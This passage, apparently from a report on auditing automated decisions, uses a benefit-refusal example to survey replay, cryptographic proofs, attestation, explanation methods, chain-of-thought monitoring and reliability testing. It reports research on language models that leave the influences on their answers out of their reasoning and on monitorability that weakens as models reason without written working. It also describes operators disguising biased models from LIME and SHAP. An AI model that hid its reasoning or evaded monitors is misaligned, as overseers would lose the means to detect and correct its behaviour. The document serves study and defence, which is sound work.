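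The fix was *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them.

Other groups have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the kernels within the month. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining overhead in SGLang at about 34%. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for reproducible output could force a whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It proposes running the fast kernels, checking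 the result, and going back to correct any token that differs.

Another approach keeps the standard kernels and controls the batches. *CoRun* (2026) reports that most fast kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape, so padding batches to fixed shapes removes most of the variation. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and layout of the batches in the runs being compared. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, fixed only the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel the server picks. On the two models they tested, existing reproducible modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per output token, while their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times, a small enough slowdown that speed is a weak reason to leave decisions impossible to reproduce.

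*Vosti* (2026) points out that the software that schedules requests and stores partial results must also behave consistently, because it determines what the kernels receive. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs could alter a model's responses, and that in models that reason at length, a small early difference could grow into a different chain of reasoning. If the agency replaces its servers before the appeal, an exact replay may no longer be possible.

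A failed replay, such as a second score of 0.6997, could therefore mean that someone falsified the log, that the agency failed to keep some component, or that the rounding differed. The tribunal's expert could run the claim many times with different batch sizes to see whether rounding alone can move the score across the threshold. If it can, the claimant has a new argument that the refusal may have depended on how many other people's claims the server was processing.

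### When the past state is gone

Some systems change between decisions. Kroll and co-authors discuss models that learn from every case they handle, so any rule the operator discloses is immediately obsolete. If the benefit model retrained each night on the previous day's claims, the agency would need a saved copy from the day of the refusal. Alternatively, it could keep one older copy and every later update, in order. That takes less space, but the replay would fail if the agency couldn't reproduce every update exactly.

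Outside services are harder to preserve. If the agency sends claims to another company's hosted language model, that company may change or withdraw the model, and the agency has no copy of its weights. The agency can save each reply and use it in a replay of the decision. The replay would check what the agency's own software did with the reply, but not whether the model would give the same reply again.

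Partial replay can still be useful. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes software that chooses how to carry out a request under a set of policies. For each choice, it records the version of every policy, the circumstances at the time and the alternatives it rejected. Chernov tested a prototype on rules from a public library for cloud computing and could re-derive every decision from its record alone. The tests did not cover the step that ranks the permitted options. In the benefit case, anyone can confirm from the log that 0.7001 is above 0.7000, but confirming that version 3.2 gives the claim a score of 0.7001 requires the model.

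### Fixing the rule in advance

Even an exact replay shows only that a certain version of the system produces the logged decision. A different version may have produced it originally. Many US jurisdictions require certified voting software, yet Kroll and co-authors report that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions to get bug fixes or extra features. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the page for an event on AI verification, says that an outside evaluation of a language model may likewise no longer be valid if the developer has since modified the model.

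Publishing the model would let anyone rerun it, but it might help fraudulent claimants manipulate their scores. Kroll and co-authors therefore propose ways to check a rule while keeping it secret. The checks are meant to show that the agency applied the same rule to everyone, fixed it before knowing who the claimants were, and can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs. Kroll and co-authors call this *procedural regularity*.

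The basic tool is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. In January, the agency combines its model, code and threshold in one file, m. It picks a long random number, r, called the opening key, and computes a hash, the kind of short code that links entries in a tamper-evident log:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

The agency publishes c in an official gazette and keeps m and r secret. Outsiders can't work out the file from c. They also can't check guesses against c, as they could with hashed incomes, because they don't know r.

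In June, a court orders the agency to hand over m and r, and an expert recomputes the hash. If it matches, the agency had settled on this file by January, before the claim arrived. If officials had lowered the threshold from 0.7002 to 0.7000 after January, the hash would differ.

The agency could still commit to a meaningless file or claim to have lost the key. The court would then know that something was wrong but not what the agency was hiding. A commitment also can't show that the agency used the file to decide the claim.

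### Proving that the committed rule produced the decision

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a decision followed from the agency's rule without revealing the rule. The agency publishes separate commitments to its rule, the claimant's data and the decision, along with a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. The claimant can receive the keys that open the data and decision commitments, and so check the income figure. If every claimant's proof refers to the same rule commitment, the agency used one rule for all of them.

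To build the proof, the agency rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. Checking all the equations would take too long, so the verifier runs randomized tests that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Many systems do this with the *sumcheck protocol*, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies as a main building block of proofs about neural networks.

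Suppose the agency has committed to the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y produces these values when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The agency adds the two cases for y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, which makes 3 + 4x equal to 23. The agency sends the formula for x = 5, which is 11 + y. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 11 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 23.
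3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, which makes 11 + y equal to 18. The agency opens its commitment at f(5, 7), and the value there is also 18.

An agency that falsely claimed a total of 11 would have to send a wrong formula in step 1, such as 3 + 5x. This formula agrees with the correct one only at x = 0. For any other x, the agency would have to defend a false total in step 2, and the mismatch would almost certainly appear when it opened the commitment.

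Real systems draw the random numbers from a very large range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the error in one such system at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹. The verifier does much less work with this method because a sum of 2ⁿ terms needs only n rounds, or about 30 for a billion terms. Zero-knowledge versions also add random masks so that the answers don't reveal the hidden values.

### How large a model can be, and what a proof costs

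Proofs for large models were impractical until recently. noze's online overview, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters on one processor core. The rates below come from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg. They are only roughly comparable because the systems use different hardware, security levels and number formats.

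| System | Model | Parameters | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 2.9 | Ordinary server processor |
| zkLLM | Not named | 13 billion | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | One H100 GPU |

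Generating a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and costs 6.4 cents in GPU time. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. If the benefit agency used a language model of this size on 10,000 claims of that length, the proofs would cost about $640 and occupy one GPU for nearly 11 days. A public agency could afford that for decisions about people's income.

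Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a secret model, so the system suits auditors of models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, hides the weights. But by default its proof covers only the next token after a given text, and it doesn't cover random sampling. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices and the point where the reply stops.

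Both systems prove the calculation of an integer version of the model. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, which removes the rounding problem, but the integer version can behave differently from the original. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. If a provider tested the original model and then served the integer version, the test results would not automatically apply to the version it served. If it served the original and proved the integer version, the proof would cover a different calculation from the one that produced the user's answer.

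### Asking the hardware

*Hardware attestation* avoids most of this extra computation because the model runs at close to normal speed on a processor with special security features. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, and that software can then hash the model file. A verifier sends the server a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing the hashes and that number. Including the number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

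The verifier sends data only after the machine passes this check, and encrypts it so that no other machine can read it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which only servers that pass this kind of check can decrypt users' data. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the company has also committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to particular weights.

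Xia and colleagues note that attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the design of its protected area. An attacker who extracted the signing key could produce false reports. The agency must also connect each decision to the attested server at the time it makes the decision, for example by having the server sign its results, because a later report can't establish what the chip ran earlier.

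### Testing for a swapped model from outside

A provider may offer neither proofs nor attestation, and it has a motive to substitute a smaller or more heavily compressed model, which costs less to run. An outsider with a trusted copy of the advertised model can check for a substitution by sending the same prompts to the copy and to the provider's service and comparing the answers.

One different answer is weak evidence that the models differ, since Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers from a single model to the same prompt. The tester has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the trusted copy gives "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace in 8 of 1,000 answers. If that answer appears in 12 of 1,000 from the provider's service, chance could easily explain the difference. Chance would explain 40 of 1,000 very poorly, provided that the answers are independent. Answers from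 the same batch may not be, so the tester should spread the requests over time and use many prompts.

Even a clear difference doesn't identify the cause. The provider might have switched to a cheaper model, changed a hidden instruction or bought new GPUs. Finding no difference doesn't rule out substitution, because a provider that substitutes the model in 1% of requests would barely change the frequencies, and one that recognises the test prompts could send them all to the genuine model. The test also covers only the service as it runs now, which may differ from the one that handled a disputed claim last winter.

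A cooperating provider can make the comparison much more precise. Solberg describes TOPLOC, a method that hashes features of the model's internal values during a request. A verifier with the same model can repeat the calculation and check whether the values are close enough. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the verifier needs the weights and the result is statistical.

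### Why a verified computation can give a bad decision

Suppose the agency adopts the strongest of these methods, committing to its rule in January and then publishing a valid proof that this rule produced the refusal. The proof shows only that the refusal follows from the rule and the income the agency entered. It does not show that the decision was sound, because it would be equally valid if that income were out of date.

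The agency could require the tax authority to sign each income figure and include a signature check in the proof. That would rule out a figure that a caseworker invented, but not an outdated one, because the authority would have signed last year's figure too. Kroll and co-authors acknowledge a similar gap in their visa lottery design. The operator could add fictitious applicants and give any visa they won to someone it favoured. Proving that every entry belongs to a real applicant is technically difficult.

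Kroll and co-authors stress that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Every proof would still pass if the agency had set its threshold at 0.2000 and refused nearly everyone.

Some claims about fairness are precise enough to prove. For instance, the agency could show that changing the claimant's recorded gender would not affect the decision. A model that never reads the gender field would pass this check even if it penalised irregular incomes and women had irregular incomes more often. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to Kroll and co-authors, argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code.

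The proof would still narrow the dispute by ruling out that the agency used a special rule for this claimant or moved the threshold after seeing the score. The claimant's lawyer could then concentrate on the income figure, the choice of 0.7000, and why the model gave irregular income so much weight.

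## Whether a record can show why a system decided as it did

The claimant's lawyer wants to know why the model scored the claim at 0.7001. That question can mean three things, and evidence that helps answer one may be useless for the others.

The lawyer may want the *causal path*, the calculations that turned the details of the claim into the score. If the agency can replay the decision, it can print every step. A statistician could follow the printout for a model with a few dozen numbers, but nobody could follow it for a model with millions.

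The lawyer may instead want a *counterfactual*, a change to the inputs that would have turned the refusal into a payment. Finding one requires running the model on altered claims, but it doesn't require understanding how the model works.

Or the lawyer may want the *justification*, the grounds that make the refusal correct under the benefit's rules. Suppose the only legal condition for the benefit is an income below a set limit. The model may still give repeat claimants higher scores because more of them were ineligible in the past. The earlier claims would then be a cause of the refusal but not a legal ground for it. The agency has to supply the legal ground, and the relevant record is the one of officials' decision that a score of 0.7000 was enough to refuse someone.

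### Two true answers to one refusal

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. It defines such an explanation as a statement of the values that certain variables had, and of other values that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the two sets of values differ as little as possible.

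The agency could truthfully tell the claimant either of these:

- If the income on file had been 13,900 instead of 14,200, the score would have been 0.6980 and the agency would have paid.
- If the claimant had made no earlier claims, the score would have been 0.5001 and the agency would have paid.

Only the income explanation helps the claimant, who has a payslip showing that the income on file is out of date. A letter that mentioned only the earlier claims would be accurate but would not reveal the mistake. The 2017 proposal recommends offering several counterfactuals for this reason, but someone still has to choose them. They can't simply choose the smallest change, because there is no agreed way to compare a difference of 300 in income with a difference of one earlier claim.

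A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. The statement about 13,900 assumes that nothing else changes, but someone who earns less because an employer cut their hours may also have a less regular income, which could push the score back up.

Still, counterfactuals are easy to check. A tribunal with access to the model can enter 13,900 and see what comes out.

### How LIME and SHAP divide up a score

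If the refusal letter names irregular income as the main factor, the agency probably used a *feature-attribution* method, which gives each input a share of the score. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. Both produce post-hoc explanations (made after the decision) by changing the inputs and observing the output.

LIME makes many altered copies of the claim and gets the model's score for each. It then looks for a simple formula, g, that gives similar scores to the model, f, for copies close to the real claim. It does this by making the following total as small as possible:

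Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) gives more weight to copies closer to the claim, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the number of inputs the formula uses. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

SHAP can use the same kind of calculation, but it takes its weights from game theory on how to divide a payoff fairly among players. It compares the claim with a background group, and the inputs' shares must add up to the difference between the claim's score and the group's average score.

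Suppose the benefit model doesn't simply add up separate amounts, and irregular income counts for more when the claimant has claimed before:

| Income | Earlier claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | No | 0.4001 |
| Irregular | No | 0.5001 |
| Steady | Yes | 0.4501 |
| Irregular | Yes (the actual claim) | 0.7001 |

With the top row as the background, SHAP adds the two facts in both orders. If irregular income comes first, it contributes 0.1000 and the earlier claims contribute 0.2000. If the earlier claims come first, they contribute 0.0500 and irregular income contributes 0.2500. The averages are 0.1750 for irregular income and 0.1250 for earlier claims, which sum to the difference of 0.3000.

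If LIME gives nearly all the weight to copies with a single fact changed, it assigns 0.2500 to irregular income and 0.2000 to earlier claims. These add up to more than 0.3000 because both include the effect of the combination. If LIME weights all four rows equally, it gives the same figures as SHAP.

Changing the background group can alter which factor ranks first. If SHAP compares the claimant with seasonal workers who have irregular incomes and no earlier claims, irregular income gets a share of 0 and earlier claims get 0.2000. The letter would then name earlier claims as the main factor, although the model and the claim are the same. None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things. Anyone who wants to check the explanation later therefore needs a record of the method, its settings and the background group.

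### Explanations that hide a biased model

These differences can arise when everyone is honest, but Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator can also control the content of the explanation. Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create don't resemble any real case. An operator can therefore build a model that discriminates when it is used on real people but not when it is tested on the artificial copies.

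The researchers tested this on three sets of data, including the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants. Their hidden COMPAS model used only race. On the artificial copies, the disguised version used an invented feature unrelated to race. For one defendant, the disguise changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and its coefficient for the invented feature from 0 to 0.42. The invented feature replaced race as LIME's most important factor for every COMPAS record in the test set.

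SHAP was harder to fool. The same disguise displaced race in 84% of the COMPAS records, and the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased model in only 91% of cases, compared with 100% for the version built to fool LIME.

A simple comparison of outcomes would expose the disguise, because the model still sorted real defendants by race. Researchers have also worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). But even an honest agency has some reason for concern, because its explanations may depend partly on how the model treats claims that nobody could make.

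### The bouncer problem

LIME and SHAP need to query a model many times, whereas a claimant gets one decision and one explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the claimant's position to that of someone turned away from a nightclub by a bouncer who discriminates by skin colour and gives another reason. They argue as follows:

1. The person sees only the decision and the explanation in their own case. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider may lie.
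2. There are some inputs that the provider must not use or does not want to admit using. A model is *legitimate* if changing those inputs never changes its decision.
3. A genuine explanation holds generally. If white shoes are the reason for a refusal, the bouncer must refuse everyone who wears them.
4. The person can check that the reason fits their own case, because they are wearing white shoes and the bouncer refused them. They can't check whether it holds for anyone else.
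5. For any one person and decision, some legitimate model would have made the same decision. In fact half of all possible legitimate models would, because each one that refuses this person has an opposite that admits them.
6. The provider can therefore decide with a discriminatory model and take its explanation from a legitimate one that happens to agree in this case.

An investigator who sees only one decision and its explanation therefore can never detect the lie. Zhao's proof about missing log entries relies on the same argument, since two different histories leave the investigator with identical evidence. A signed log would prove only that the agency gave this explanation.

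Le Merrer and Trédan try to catch the lie by looking for an *incoherent pair*, two cases that match on every legitimate input but get different decisions. In one of their examples, the bouncer refuses a 62-year-old for wearing a disguise but admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. Every discriminatory model has at least one such pair and no legitimate model has any, so searching all possible inputs would show whether a model discriminates, but most models have far too many inputs to try.

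Le Merrer and Trédan used 1,000 German credit records to estimate how long a random search would take. They trained 30 neural networks to predict credit risk and swapped the values of four sensitive inputs between real profiles. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of the decisions, while swapping only the field for sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

If a proportion p of pairs is incoherent, the chance of missing them all in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get this chance below 1%, a tester needs 107 pairs when p is 4.25%, and 1,704 when p is 0.27%. Le Merrer and Trédan state 99% confidence but give 160 and 2,555 pairs, which are the figures for 99.9%.

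A researcher with unrestricted access to the system could manage this many queries, but a benefit claimant would have to submit false claims, and a provider can limit how many queries anyone makes. Like the proof about the claimant's recorded gender, the method misses indirect discrimination because it tests only what happens when a forbidden input changes.

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users could pool their results, or that cryptography could help. The commitments and proofs described earlier would be one way to use cryptography here. If the agency proved that each decision came from its committed rule, an expert with access to that rule could check whether the explanation came from the same rule.

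### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Slack and colleagues summarise her argument as saying that post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful to the model and that they present correlations instead of the model's original computation. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a copy of it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

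The benefit agency could replace its model with a table of points for income, household size and earlier claims. The claimant could then add up the points, see how they led to the decision, and work out by hand whether different facts would have changed it.

A common objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes, and a claimant might prefer a correct decision from an opaque model to a wrong one from a clear table. Rudin argues that simple models need not be less accurate. The agency could test this by building both models from the same past claims and comparing how many eligible people each one refuses.

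Readable models can also discriminate indirectly. Slack and colleagues cite work by Kroll and co-authors, among others, showing that such bias is hard to detect and prevent even in a fully transparent model. A readable model also does not protect people from a provider that shows them a different one. Le Merrer and Trédan demonstrated their attack on decision trees, a standard example of an interpretable model, by removing the forbidden branches before producing the explanation.

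The last two objections apply at least as strongly to black-box models. For a decision based on a dozen recorded facts, Rudin's case is strong unless a comparison shows a real loss of accuracy. It is harder to apply to systems that read letters or medical images, where a short table of points is unlikely to be enough.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. The agency can log this text as another possible record of why the model decided as it did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines such reasoning as *faithful* to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer.

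Researchers can't easily observe how a model reaches an answer, so they often plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young then ran a larger version with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Models made 10,276 such switches across the five kinds of written hint. Some may have happened by chance, because a model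 can give different answers to the same question.

Another language model, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. It was 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer and 79.4% for a hint said to come from unauthorised access to the answer key.

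The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. A second method, which counted certain keywords as acknowledgment, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with the judge's 53.9%, partly because a model can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided its answer. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's, and more explicit hints may explain some of the difference. No single percentage is therefore a reliable measure of faithfulness, but both studies found many influences that the reasoning left out.

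Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. An agency that keeps only the final letter may lose most of the useful evidence.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for it on standard test questions. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two logically contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

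Investigators have a strong lead if the recorded reasoning for a refusal mentions the claimant's nationality, but they can't conclude that nationality played no part just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Such leads still help people who supervise AI systems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in this method alongside others, but warn that it may be fragile.

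Recent evidence supports the warning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

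Models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives AISI's estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Assessing a benefit claim may well be easier than that, so a model could reach its decision without needing the reasoning it writes.

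OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and that some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI had found that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that further training after the initial stage reduced it. The effect of training on this control may therefore depend on how developers train the models.

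Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful, and in models they had not altered this way. But reasoning that lets a reader predict a refusal may still leave out what caused it.

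### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. They often use a *probe*, a small program trained to detect from the activations whether the model represents a particular fact. Young cites research on whether probes can find information about an answer's correctness that is missing from the written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also looks for evidence inside the model rather than in its written output.

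If the agency used a language model and kept its weights and the original inputs, an expert could also use these methods to test whether the claimant's nationality affected a single decision. The expert would replay the claim and use a probe to look for signs of nationality in the model's activations. Finding them would show that the information was present, but not that it affected the score. The expert could then alter those activations and run the rest of the calculation again. If the score fell well below 0.7000, that would be evidence that nationality had mattered, even if the written reasoning never mentioned it.

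The expert has to suspect nationality before looking for it, and the probe may work less well on this claim than on the cases used to train it. Altering the activations may also change more than the expert intended. AISI believes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. If the test pointed to earlier claims instead of nationality, the tribunal would still have to decide whether the law allows the agency to count them against the claimant.

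## How much testing can establish before a system is used

The evidence so far has concerned a past refusal. Before the agency approved version 3.2 of its model, the manager had to judge how the model would treat future claims. Such judgments usually rest on tests, and a simple formula gives the most that a run of successful tests can show.

### The rule of three

Suppose the model decides an unknown fraction p of claims wrongly. If the agency tests it on n claims drawn at random, the chance of seeing no wrong decision is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression that gave the chance of missing every incoherent pair. The 95% upper limit on p is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

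(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean tests, the agency can claim an error rate of at most about 1%. To claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean tests. One wrong decision raises the limit to about 4.74/n, and the agency would then need about 47,400 tests to make the same claim.

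The 95% describes the testing method, which would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time if the true rate were above the limit. The probability that this model's rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the agency had reason to believe before the test.

For systems that run continuously, testing can be measured in hours of operation instead of number of tests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft equipment have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years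 for a thousand copies running in parallel.

### Looking for a shortcut

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study by Butler and Finelli, examined the main ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests.

One approach was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet a typical aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

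Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testing had taken 22 times as long as the program could then run, on average, before failing again. By the 130th, it had taken about 70 times as long. Returns diminish because testing reveals the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

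Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, it could be as high as about 1%. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, two benefit models trained on the same past claims could both go wrong on irregular incomes.

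The exception is a system that makes decisions rarely but takes little time to test. Butler and Finelli worked out the expected testing time before one failure, for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission and tests that take a tenth of a second each:

| How often the system receives an input | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
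| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, which makes the lower rows optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all.

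The benefit model could score 30,000 claims in seconds, but testing it also requires someone to know the right answer to each claim. If a caseworker took half an hour per claim, checking them all would take 15,000 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. The agency could use old decisions instead, but if caseworkers were wrong on 1 claim in 200, the model's agreement with them could not establish an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

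### Driving to a result

Driverless cars are the best-known example of this arithmetic. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

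Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance. This is a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. For all crashes with injuries, Waymo reports an 82% reduction. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study of about 50 million driverless miles by the US insurance institute IIHS, reports a similar reduction of 81%.

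Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its total is close to the 275 million miles required if nobody dies, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national death rate is also a poor comparison, because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's published results cover surface streets in a few cities.

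So operators can now support strong claims about injuries, which happen often enough to count. But they got most of that evidence by carrying passengers, so they did not have it when they had to decide whether to start.

### When real cases differ from the tests

The rule of three assumes that the tests are *representative*, meaning that each kind of case is as common in the tests as in use. Suppose the benefit model wrongly refuses 0.5% of eligible people with steady incomes and 10% of those with irregular incomes. If 5% of the test claims involve irregular incomes, the overall rate is:

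0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.98%

The model comfortably meets its requirement of 2%. A recession then raises the share of irregular incomes to 25%:

0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 10% = 2.88%

The model now fails, although nobody has changed it. The cause is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases people built or tested a system on and those it handles in use. Testing more claims from before the recession would only have given a more precise figure for that earlier mix of claims.

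Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers have no general way to convert a result from one environment to another. In the benefit example, the agency can recalculate the overall rate because it knows the rate for each group, which requires enough tests in every group. If seasonal workers make up 1% of 30,000 test claims, the agency has only 300 tests for them. Even if the system makes no errors in those tests, its error rate for seasonal workers could still be 1%. The same shortage of cases limits audits for bias.

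The agency also has to think of the right groups. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. None of its cities gets much snow, so the results support no claim about driving in a blizzard, however many miles the cars cover in those cities. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system can be dependable under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state which conditions it covers.

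### Tests that repeat one another

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the agency can find only 3,000 suitable claims and makes ten copies of each, changing the income slightly in each copy. If the model always gets all ten copies of a claim right or all ten wrong, the 30,000 tests provide no more information than 3,000. The bound is then 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

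Reusing tests creates a subtler dependence between the model and the tests. If developers adjust the model until it passes a fixed set of claims, it passes partly because it was fitted to those claims. An agency can prevent this by keeping some claims secret from the developers and replacing them once anyone has used the results to change the model.

### What an update does to old results

The bound applies to only one version of a system. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. He defends its conclusion that it takes a long time to support a claim of acceptable safety when the only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

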